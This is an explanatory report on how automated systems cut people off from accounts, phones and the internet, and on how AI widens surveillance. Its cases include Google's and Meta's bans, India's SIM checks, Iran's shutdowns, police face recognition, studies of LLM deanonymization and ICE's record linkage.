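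In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. She alleged that its model had scored applicants partly on the average default rate at their college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Under such a model, an engineer with a good salary could score worse because other students from her college had defaulted. The attorney general also alleged that a fixed rule had rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for discrimination and had given some people inaccurate reasons for refusal. Earnest agreed to test its models and improve its oversight of them, and no court ruled on the allegations.

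Federal agencies are now much less likely to bring a claim like the one about colleges in this case, because it rested on disparate impact. President Trump's 2025 order against enforcing that doctrine covers lending as well as employment. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and in 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under a separate housing law that covers mortgages. Borrowers with student loans and credit cards depend more on states willing to investigate lenders under their own laws, as Massachusetts did.

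## How people lose phone service, online accounts and internet access

Banks often confirm a payment by sending a code to the customer's phone, so losing a phone number can leave someone unable to use a bank account that is still open. People also need email accounts and internet connections to reach many other services. A company can close one person's account, a ministry can have millions of phone numbers disconnected, and a government can take a whole country offline. AI plays the largest role when a company suspends an account and the smallest in a national shutdown, which doesn't require it.

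### Google's false child-abuse flags

In February 2021 Mark, a father in San Francisco, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to track the problem. A nurse then asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment. His phone backed up the photos to Google's servers, and two days later Google disabled his account, according to The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022).

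Since 2009 technology companies have compared uploads with a database of known child abuse images. In 2018 Google added a machine learning model that recognises abuse images nobody has catalogued. The model can find children whom the police don't know about, but it has to classify new pictures, and it misclassified Mark's. Google's procedure is for an employee to confirm each flag, so a person probably confirmed this one. The photos were explicit, and nothing in them showed that a parent had taken them for medical reasons.

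Mark lost more than a decade of email, his contacts and the photos of his son's first years. Google also provided his mobile plan, so he lost his phone number, and without the number or the email address he could not receive the security codes for his other accounts. A police investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but could not reach him to tell him. Google refused to restore his account even after Mark sent it the police report. According to EFF, a US digital rights group, Google employees had looked through his entire collection of family photos. Google stood by its decision, saying that its reviewers had seen no rash and had also found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark thought the video was probably of his wife and son one morning.

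A father in Houston lost his Google account the same way that week, while he was buying a house. The police cleared him too, but Google refused to give the account back.

Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). Two known mistakes are too few to estimate the error rate, but if 1% of those decisions were wrong, Google wrongly disabled more than 2,700 accounts. Official figures can include such errors. The US centre that receives these reports said it had alerted the authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims that year, a count that included both men's sons.

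### The disputed bans at Meta

In 2025 tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their Facebook or Instagram accounts, often for alleged child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes a dress shop owner in Eindhoven who lost the 5,000 followers she had gained over five years, and some of her clients. A man with advanced lung cancer lost access to the private groups where patients exchange advice about treatment.

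In June 2025, Meta acknowledged that it had banned some Facebook Groups by mistake, but it denied a wider problem. It also said that wrongful suspensions had not increased, according to Slashdot's *What Made Meta Suddenly Ban Tens of Thousands of Accounts?* (2025). Yet Meta often restored accounts after the BBC asked about them, which shows that some bans were wrong, though not how many.

Meta's rules for banning accounts are hard for users to follow. It bans an account either for one extremely serious violation or for a series of lesser ones, which it counts as "strikes" that expire after a year. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, found that two of the company's pages gave different numbers of strikes for the same penalty. On Instagram, Meta has almost no penalty short of a permanent ban. It can stop a user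 from broadcasting live, but only accounts with more than 1,000 followers have that feature.

The Board received more than 750 public comments on the case. Many users wrote that Meta had never explained their ban, or that they could neither appeal nor download their content. Others said that hackers had used their accounts to break the rules. Nobody has verified these claims, and some of these users may well have deserved their bans.

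In March 2026 Meta announced that it would give AI a larger role in banning accounts and handling appeals, and later laid off some of the staff who did this work. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) reports that Meta defended its new tools by saying they make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. Meta added that its older tools had made the disputed bans that The New York Times asked about.

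The new tools may well be better, but Meta's percentages don't show how many people it bans by mistake. If staff wrongly banned 1,000 people in a given set of cases, software with 13% fewer errors would still wrongly ban 870. The total could rise if the software handles more cases. In Europe the same bans can extend to WhatsApp, which many people rely on for work and childcare.

### India's search for duplicate faces

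The Indian government limits most people to nine SIM cards each, and to six in some regions. Fraudsters get more by using forged documents in different names. To find them, India's Department of Telecommunications uses a machine learning system called ASTR, which compares subscribers' photographs and groups the faces that look alike. When faces in a group are registered under different names, the phone company asks the subscribers to prove their identity again and disconnects the numbers of those who fail the check.

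The news site Entrackr reported that by 2023 the department had examined 870 million connections and flagged 4.09 million, of which phone companies had disconnected 3.66 million. The department's later figures are 1.34 billion connections examined, more than 6.7 million flagged and 5.9 million disconnected. India's Ministry of Communications (2026) told parliament that disconnections had passed 8.8 million by February 2026.

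Even excellent software can produce many false matches when searching for duplicates in such a large collection. With 1.34 billion photographs, there are about 900 quadrillion possible pairs. If the software wrongly matched two strangers only once in a trillion comparisons, it would still produce about 900,000 false matches. Comparing faces only within a region, or checking other details as well, would reduce this number.

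There seems to be no official count of wrongful disconnections. The closest thing to one is the number of connections flagged but not disconnected, which was about 800,000 in the department's later figures, or 12% of those flagged. Some of these subscribers presumably proved their identity, but others may still have been waiting for a check, as the remaining cases were in 2023.

The 5.9 million disconnections could also include mistakes, because failing an identity check doesn't prove fraud. A migrant worker may miss the company's message. A shop may have registered a customer's SIM with someone else's documents, and the government had blacklisted more than 40,000 SIM sellers by 2023. The ministry has also disconnected 3.95 million numbers based on 793,000 reports from the public, or about five numbers per report. It did not explain this ratio in its statement.

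People can also lose services while their number still works. Since May 2025 the department has given suspicious numbers a risk score of medium, high or very high, which banks and payment companies use to delay or refuse transactions. They say this has prevented potential fraud of more than 14 billion rupees (roughly $150 million). That estimate is based partly on refused payments, some of which may have been legitimate.

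### Iran's shutdowns of 2026

Governments imposed 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most on record, according to Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*. The digital rights group counted 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* reports that 75 of the 2025 shutdowns continued into 2026. These totals don't measure how many people lost access, because a shutdown may affect one district or a whole country.

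Iran, a country of about 90 million people, had two national shutdowns in early 2026. On 8 January, as protests spread, the authorities cut international internet traffic, the domestic network, mobile phones and landlines. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) calls it arguably the most complete shutdown in history. Some Iranians could call abroad again after four and a half days, but text messages still did not work, according to the Associated Press's *People in Iran describe heavy security and some damage in first calls* (2026). The internet shutdown lasted 21 days. Security forces massacred thousands of protesters and bystanders within two days during the shutdown, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

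Iran's authorities cut the country off from the internet again on 28 February, after the United States and Israel attacked, and traffic fell by 98%. They began restoring access after 88 days, according to *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026).

When phone service fails, people cannot call an ambulance and hospitals cannot call their patients. Liberties' *Anxious Observers, Trapped*, a first-hand account from Tehran, describes a surgeon who kept a patient at the clinic overnight after a minor operation, partly because the phones might fail again and leave the patient unable to report an emergency. Human Rights Watch warned that people could not find out where strikes were happening or how to reach medical care safely. Nobody seems to have counted the resulting deaths.

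Banking kept working during earlier internet shutdowns in Iran, but not in January, according to Chatham House's *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026). In March new disruptions spread to the domestic banking system (Filterwatch's *Is Iran Bracing for a Repeat of January?* (2026)). According to official figures cited in Shafaq News' *Iran internet shutdown drives 7.86% drop in transactions* (2026), 41 days of disruption over the winter eliminated at least 246 million electronic payments. That is about 2% of the payments expected that season, and the losses fell mainly on the days when people could not pay.

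Iranian officials made these decisions, and the government has defended its restrictions by citing Article 79 of the constitution, which allows limits on rights in wartime and emergencies (Arab News' *Iran's internet blackout leaves millions isolated*). Disconnecting everyone requires no AI, because network operators only have to stop carrying traffic when ordered. Some restrictions may have a military reason, since armed forces also use mobile networks. But Human Rights Watch considered the blanket shutdown disproportionate, and in 2015 UN experts said that such "kill switches" can never be justified under human rights law, even during a conflict.

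### How governments block some traffic and allow the rest

A total shutdown also hurts the government that orders it. Filterwatch cites an estimate that Iran's January shutdown cost 5 trillion tomans a day, then about $35 million, and thinks this was one reason the authorities began to let approved services through. By mid-February the network's equipment was largely working again, but traffic was only 59% of its earlier level and YouTube use had barely recovered. According to the German broadcaster DW, more than 50,000 people have privileged SIM cards that avoid the usual restrictions.

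To block only some internet services, a government has to sort traffic. Filtering equipment on the network compares each connection's destination and technical characteristics with a list of rules, then lets the connection through, slows it down or drops it. Encryption hides the content of a message but not everything about the connection. A machine learning model can use the remaining patterns to estimate which app someone is using, so the equipment can block a messaging app while card payments continue. The model can also mistake a company's secure connection for a banned app, which would cut off the company's staff.

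In September 2025, a leak of more than 100,000 internal documents showed how the Chinese firm Geedge Networks sells this technology. Fang Binxing, known as the father of China's national censorship system, the Great Firewall, founded the company in 2018. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports four foreign customers named in the documents. Kazakhstan was the earliest, followed by Ethiopia around 2021 and Pakistan and Myanmar in 2023. In Myanmar, Geedge helped the military government block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp. Its equipment can also apply different rules in different regions, or cut a region off completely.

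In Pakistan, the Geedge system replaced one that used technology from the Canadian company Sandvine, and it includes components from American and French companies, according to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025). The French company, Thales, replied that Geedge's product did not need its licensing software to work. Amnesty found almost no transparency about what the system blocks.

The Geedge Networks leak included the firewall's source code, so outsiders don't have to rely on the company's sales documents. For *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) built and ran a copy of the firewall. They identified the kinds of traffic it can recognise and the format of its blocking rules. People choose what goes into those rules, and the software applies them to millions of connections.

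Selective blocking is also easier to miss than a blackout. In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) tested web domains from the leak in five locations and found 298,955 censored domains that were on neither of the two lists researchers most often use to look for censorship. These were 94% of all the censored domains they found in the leak, so measurements based on the usual lists have probably missed a great deal of censorship.

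### The case for automated enforcement

Companies could not check everything by hand. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta sent the US reporting centre more than 2 million reports of child sexual exploitation from its apps, or about 22,000 a day, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. More than 486,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children. Without software to look for this material, much of it would stay online until a victim or another user reported it.

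Slow enforcement violates people's rights too. In the case before the Oversight Board, an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta did not review either threat promptly, and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board agreed with Meta's decision to ban the user permanently. People whom Meta had wrongly banned also got a decision only after someone intervened, in their case a reporter who called the press office.

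Automated enforcement against phone scams also has clear benefits. India's government says that a system for blocking calls from abroad that falsely display Indian numbers has reduced such calls by nearly 99%. The system stopped 13.5 million of them in one 24-hour period. Blocking a fake call does far less harm to an innocent person than disconnecting their phone.

The need for speed justifies immediately stopping a suspected abuser from posting or sending messages, but not deleting ten years of their email a week later. A company could block new activity, preserve the evidence, and let the person read old messages and receive security codes until someone has decided an appeal. The Board suggested a similar measure for Instagram, a temporary read-only mode for people whose posts break the rules. Continued access would not suit every case, since a hacker who has taken over an account should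 not receive its security codes.

### How quickly appeals work, and how often they succeed

Reported cases give some idea of how long people wait:

| User | Accusation | Outcome | Time without the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark, San Francisco (Google) | Child abuse images | Google refused his appeals, even after the police cleared him | Still without it 18 months later |
| Duncan Edmonstone, cancer patient (Facebook) | Breaking cybersecurity rules | Meta restored the account | 12 days |
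| "Lucia", Texas (Instagram) | Child sexual exploitation | Meta restored the account about seven hours after the BBC asked about it | Just over two weeks |
| "Ryan", former teacher (Instagram) | Child sexual exploitation | A human reviewer upheld the ban, then Meta apologised, restored the account and banned him again | About two months the first time |
| Yassmine Boussihmed, shop owner (Instagram) | Breaking account integrity rules | Meta restored the account after the BBC asked about it | About four months |

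Journalists chose these cases, so they are not typical of all appeals, but they show that a quick answer may be a poor one. Camille Hanson, who teaches English online to almost a million followers, received a final refusal within a week. Meta says humans handle such decisions, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, but Ryan's case shows that a human can also confirm a mistake.

Reversal rates for account bans would be more informative, but the Oversight Board's decision gives none. It asks platforms to publish detailed figures on how they enforce the bans. The best available substitute comes from the EU, where the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give reasons, bars them from deciding complaints by automated means alone, and lets users take a dispute to an independent body. According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about content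 on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The platforms' own appeals therefore leave many mistakes uncorrected, but 52% is not the error rate for all moderation decisions, because people with strong cases are more likely to go to an independent body. The bodies' decisions are not binding, and users outside the EU have no such right to independent review.

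People cut off by a national shutdown have even less chance of a timely appeal. Togo shut down the internet during protests in September 2017. The court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, ruled nearly three years later, in June 2020, that the shutdown had violated freedom of expression.

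## How AI widens surveillance and what that does to privacy

People leave records whenever they use a phone, an online account or an internet connection. For a long time, the cost of staff limited what a state could do with these records. Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated in 2014 that secretly following a suspect by car cost US police about $275 an hour, while a GPS tracker left on the car for four weeks cost 36 cents an hour. Even where collecting data was cheap, officers still had to study the recordings, read the messages and identify the people in them. AI can now do much of this work, so an agency can afford to watch everyone instead of a few suspects.

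Software can identify people by their faces, infer facts they never disclosed, and link records about them from separate databases. Police have used face recognition on the public for years and have arrested the wrong people because of it. The evidence on inference comes mostly from experiments.

### How a face match works

Face recognition uses statistical models trained on large collections of photographs. The software converts a face into a list of numbers, called a template, and calculates how similar two templates are. Some British police systems ignore any pair that scores below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. A phone compares its owner's face with one stored template, but a police camera has far more chances to make a mistake because it compares each passer-by with everyone on a watchlist, which may contain thousands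 of people.

Suppose a million people walk past a camera and its software wrongly matches one in 10,000, producing about 100 false alerts. If ten wanted people are in the crowd and the software catches nine, only about 8% of the alerts are correct. The same arithmetic applies to fraud scores.

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) does much better than this. In the year to September 2025, 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts were correct. Its software wrongly matched only about one face in 300,000, and there were almost 700 correct alerts for every million faces, compared with nine in the example. If only ten people in a million were wanted, about a quarter of the alerts would be wrong at the Met's error rate. In 2020, 87.5% of the Met's alerts were false, according to South East Londoner, so the technology has also improved a great deal.

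A correct alert means the software recognised someone on the watchlist, which is not always a reason to arrest them. The 2,067 correct alerts led to 962 arrests. Watchlists can include people under court-imposed conditions, such as registered sex offenders, and officers may stop them just to check that they are complying. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) complained that most people flagged were not wanted for arrest.

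### Wrongful arrests in the United States

Police also use face recognition after a crime by comparing a picture of the suspect with a large database. The search usually returns a list of similar faces, and the best match may be an innocent person if the culprit is not in the database.

By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition, mostly of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault after police ran a face recognition search on a grainy picture of a partly covered face. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A grandmother in Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail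 for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and lost her home because she could not pay her bills.

Nine is a minimum, because a defendant may never learn that police used the software. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests using it in the first five years, so the known mistakes are a small share of the total. That is little comfort, because a phone call or a look at the video could have ended each of these cases.

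Asking a person to confirm a facial recognition match is a weak safeguard. A search through millions of photographs can easily find an innocent person who looks like the suspect, so a detective or witness who compares the two faces is likely to make the same mistake as the software. The Federation of American Scientists says some officers have also prompted witnesses to agree by making suggestive remarks. Only independent evidence, such as proof of where the person was on the day of the crime, can show that a convincing match is wrong.

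### Accuracy for different groups

The best facial recognition systems make about one error in 1,000 attempts in good conditions, but many systems still make more mistakes with women, Black people, East Asians and older people. Accuracy depends heavily on the software and the threshold for declaring a match, as two systems used by British police show.

In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system against a watchlist of 178,000 faces. It found no false matches at a threshold of 0.64, which the Met typically uses, and eight at thresholds of 0.60 to 0.62, with no statistically significant bias (Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, called this "a snapshot of a single version of a single system".

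The laboratory's test of the software that searches the Police National Database, published in December 2025, went badly. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the rates at which it returned a false match:

| People searched for | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

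At one of the lower match thresholds, almost one in ten facial recognition searches for Black women who were not in the database returned someone else. Police run about 25,000 facial recognition searches a month.

Police had known about the bias since September 2024. A higher threshold reduced it, but forces complained that they were getting fewer potential suspects and successfully lobbied to reverse the change, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. They chose to get more leads even though more innocent people would become suspects, most of them women or from ethnic minorities. The data protection regulator learned of the bias only a week before the results came out, which it called disappointing (ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025)). The Home Office said it had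 bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias, according to the AI Incident Database. In January 2026, police wrongly arrested an Asian man in a case that involved this kind of search.

BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged by the Met's live facial recognition cameras in the year to September 2025 were Black. The Met said this was not statistically significant. If a quarter of the people scanned were Black, the chance that at least eight of the ten would be Black is about 1 in 2,400. If 40% were, it is about 1 in 80. The Met's claim therefore holds only if around half the people it scanned were Black. The imbalance could come from the watchlist. False matches tend to occur between people who look alike, so a watchlist with many Black people on it would produce more false alerts for Black passers-by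 even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

### What British courts have decided

One of the people the Met misidentified was Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers with a group that supports young people affected by violence. In February 2024, near London Bridge, a camera matched him to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers held him for 30 minutes and demanded his fingerprints, although he had shown them several identity documents. When he refused, they threatened to arrest him.

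No British law deals specifically with police face recognition, so the courts have had to judge the forces' policies. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because its policy did not make clear who could go on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, made a similar argument against the Met's September 2024 policy but lost in April 2026. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the policy allows live face recognition only in crime or missing-person hotspots, in security operations, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. Senior officers must approve each use and consider whether it might discourage lawful protest. The court found that these rules limited officers' discretion enough.

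The ruling is narrower than the Met's description suggests. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or make a separate claim under equality law, so the court did not decide whether the resulting arrests justify scanning millions of people. Page (2026) also notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

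Police are expanding their use of live face recognition. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used it, and the government plans to buy 40 more camera vans. The Met is due to install permanent cameras on Oxford Street, London's busiest shopping street, in December 2026 (Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026)). But Essex Police paused its cameras over possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The ICO audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part (Winson, in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*).

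### What language models can infer from ordinary writing

Language models can often infer personal details from what people write online. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave models the Reddit comments of 520 users and asked them to guess traits such as age, income, occupation and location. For example, a user who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" probably drives in Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is common. The best model, GPT-4, guessed correctly on its first try about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. The researchers checked its guesses against human readers' judgements, not facts confirmed by the users, so some guesses counted as correct may have been wrong. Models have improved a great deal since then.

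Newer models can work out who wrote something. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) collected the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked AI agents with web access to identify the users. The agents named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

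In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 people to their accounts among about 89,000. When they set the system so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found the accounts of 45% of the people, compared with 0.1% for an older method that did not use language models.

Other people were much harder to identify. When the researchers tried to link users' posts in a large film forum to their posts in smaller ones, they found only 2.8% of the matches at the same precision. People who had written more were much easier to link. At 90% precision, the system linked 48% of people who had mentioned at least ten of the same films in both places, but only 3% of those who had mentioned one.

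These results probably overstate the danger to careful people. Someone who links an account to their real name may never have tried to hide, and the researchers deliberately did not test the method on truly anonymous forum accounts. They did test it on interviews with 33 scientists whose names had been withheld. It appeared to identify nine of them, but the researchers could not fully verify the matches.

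Lermen and colleagues also calculate that the method would still find at least 9% of matches at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. The evidence for this is weak because they tested only 5,000 accounts without a match. Even if none of those had produced a false match, the true false-match rate could be as high as 1 in 1,700. At that rate, almost every match the method returned would be wrong.

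Lermen and colleagues conclude that pseudonyms no longer give meaningful protection. This is about right for someone who has written under the same pseudonym for years, but it goes too far for someone who posts rarely and reveals little. The low cost of identifying people matters more than the exact success rate. If an investigator needs three hours per account, checking 100,000 government critics would take about 170 investigators a full year. Software could do it for at most $400,000. A government that does not mind mistakes could question everyone the software identifies, including people who never wrote the posts.

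AI companies could try to block such requests, but the researchers are pessimistic because the work involves ordinary tasks such as summarising and searching. Websites can hinder this work by limiting bulk downloads of users' posts.

### How the US government links records to find people

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir, to decide where to look for people it wants to deport. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, lists ELITE in its public inventory of AI uses. According to a user guide that the news site 404 Media described in January 2026, ELITE combines addresses from several sources, including the federal health department. It shows possible targets on a map, opens a file on each person, and scores how likely they are to live at the address. This kind of record matching and scoring does not require generative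 AI.

An immigration officer who testified in a federal case in Oregon compared the tool to Google Maps and acknowledged that its score was only a probability. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, officers who visit 1,000 homes with a score of 90% will go to about 100 where the person they want doesn't live.

Court cases have revealed how much data ICE has sought from other agencies. In 2025 the health department agreed to give it access to data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme that covers nearly 80 million people. Several states sued, and in December a federal judge allowed the government to share basic details such as addresses but not medical information. ICE also asked the tax authority for the addresses of 1.28 million people. The tax authority found matches for about 47,000 and handed over their addresses. In November 2025 another judge suspended the arrangement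 because it probably broke the law on taxpayer confidentiality.

The government argues that immigration officers are entitled to use information that other agencies already hold, and ICE does need accurate addresses to avoid raiding the wrong homes. But people gave these addresses to get medical care or pay taxes, and for years US authorities had encouraged undocumented immigrants to file tax returns. A mother who knows that a clinic's records may reach ICE has a reason not to take her child there, even if the child is a citizen.

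### Does surveillance stop people from speaking and reading?

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back from lawful activity because they fear being watched. The best-known evidence for it predates modern AI. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting internet and phone data on a huge scale. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined monthly visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism, such as "car bomb", between January 2012 and August 2014. Visits had been rising before the revelations, but fell by nearly 30% immediately afterwards and then continued to decline. Other groups of articles showed no similar drop.

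The exact size of this effect is uncertain. The war in Gaza in November 2012 and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 raised interest in terrorism shortly before the revelations, so some decline was likely anyway. Penney repeated the analysis without the article on Hamas, which had an unusual peak during the war, and still found a drop. His data also left out mobile readers, whose numbers were growing, and monthly totals cannot show why people stopped reading.

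Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches for terms people thought might get them into trouble with the US government also fell after June 2013. But Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) found that public interest in privacy rose only briefly and that most people's use of the web hardly changed. The effect may therefore be limited to topics people consider risky.

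More recent research covers countries where being watched is more dangerous. Stevens and colleagues (2023) interviewed activists, journalists and others in Zimbabwe, who described censoring themselves and withdrawing from political work because they believed the state was monitoring them. Interviews cannot show how common this is. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja and colleagues, 2023) provides statistical evidence from China. Local governments bought more face recognition technology after unrest, and in places that had bought more of it, good weather for protesting led to fewer protests than it did elsewhere. Fear may explain this, but police may also have used the cameras to find organisers before a protest began.

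In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent advisory body, more than a third of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events monitored by live face recognition. People don't always do what they say in surveys, and there seems to be no study of whether the cameras have reduced attendance at British protests.

### Glukhin v. Russia

One court case involved face recognition and a protester, Nikolay Glukhin. In August 2019 he travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. The figure held a banner about Kotov's prosecution. Police found pictures of Glukhin on a public channel of the messaging app Telegram and identified him. A week later they arrested him in the metro. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €280) for failing to notify the authorities of a one-man demonstration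 with an object.

Glukhin said police had used face recognition to identify him from the pictures and then live cameras to find him. Police records didn't mention face recognition, but the European Court of Human Rights accepted his account in 2023, partly because the government had not clearly denied it and did not otherwise explain how police found him so quickly. The court held unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression. He had endangered nobody, and Russian law put hardly any limits on how the technology could be used. The judges wrote that live face recognition needs the highest level of justification and that using it against peaceful protesters could discourage others from protesting.

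The judgment does not ban police from using face recognition against serious crime. It also gave Glukhin little practical protection, because Russia had left the court's parent body, the Council of Europe, in 2022 and no longer carries out the court's rulings.

### Is live face recognition proportionate?

The police have a serious case for live face recognition. It has led to more than 2,100 arrests in London since the start of 2024, about a quarter of them for violence against women and girls, and police have charged or cautioned more than 1,400 people (Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*). Those arrested include more than 100 sex offenders. The Met says that about 80% of Londoners support the technology and that a false alert has never led to an arrest.

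In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, police mounted live facial recognition cameras on street furniture such as lampposts and switched them on for 24 operations. They made 173 arrests, including one of a woman who had been at large for over 20 years, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Other deployments found far fewer people. The table combines these figures with results from Westminster (Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*), an immigration trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead (Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*) and a £320,000 trial by London's rail police (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*).

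| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | More than 470,000 | 173 | About 2,700 |
| Westminster, 2025 | More than 1 million | 147 | About 6,800 |
| Holyhead, November 2025 | About 7,500 | 1 (or another official outcome) | About 7,500 |
| London rail trial | More than 500,000 | 0 | – |

Catching wanted people is a legitimate aim, and the cameras are clearly suited to it in Croydon. But in the rail trial they produced one false match and led to no arrests, so they are not suited to it everywhere.

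It is harder to say whether scanning is necessary. The woman who had been missing for 20 years shows that ordinary methods sometimes fail, but police might have found many others on the watchlists at home. Police reported one arrest every 35 minutes, which implies about 100 hours of operations, and each operation needed a team of officers on the street. Nobody has published a comparison with the number of arrests those officers would have made by visiting last known addresses. The Met also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier, but it gives no figures for a similar area without cameras, and the extra officers alone may have deterred some crime.

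Whether the intrusion is excessive depends mostly on who is on the watchlist and what happens to everyone else's data. The Met immediately deletes the template of anyone who doesn't match, and it deletes each watchlist after the operation, so it keeps much less data from a scan than ICE keeps in its linked records. A few hours of scanning for people wanted for rape or serious violence, with clear signs and officers who accept a passport as proof of identity, is probably proportionate. The case is weaker for permanent cameras and for long lists that include people wanted for minor offences, because more innocent people are scanned and each arrest brings less benefit.

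It is weakest for civil immigration enforcement. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reports that the Home Office now wants to use the cameras for this purpose. The3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, warns that mistakes in immigration records could lead officers to stop people who have the right to be in the country. A more accurate camera would not prevent this, because it would correctly recognise somewho should never have been on the list. Errors in Home Office records have already led banks to wrongly refuse people.

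## How ranking, moderation and generated content affect public debate

Fear of surveillance keeps some people quiet. For those who do speak online, statistical models determine how many others see their posts and which posts are deleted. Generative models can also mislead these speakers' audiences or produce humiliating pictures of the speakers.

Article 19 of the civil and political covenant protects speech, access to information and the right to hold opinions without interference, and it allows no limits on the last of these. The UN committee that monitors the covenant wrote in 1996 that, under Article 25 on elections, voters must be able to form opinions free of "manipulative interference". Article 20 requires states to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement, so a platform cannot respect everyone's rights just by deleting nothing.

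These articles do not guarantee anyone an audience, and trying to change a voter's mind is a normal part of politics. Interference goes beyond that, such as concealing who is speaking or threatening people into silence, but lawyers have not agreed on exactly where it begins.

### How a feed ranks posts

Each time a user opens a social media app, the platform has thousands of posts it could show. A statistical model predicts how likely the user is to like, repost or reply to each one. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. In 2023 Twitter, now X, published its weights, which included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. This table applies those weights to two invented posts.

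| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calm explanation of the council's budget | 10% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.13 |
| An insult aimed at the councillors | 4% | 2% | 4% | 0.58 |

The insult ranks far higher, although fewer people like it, because many people will argue with it. The real formula had more terms, including a large penalty for posts that users were likely to report.

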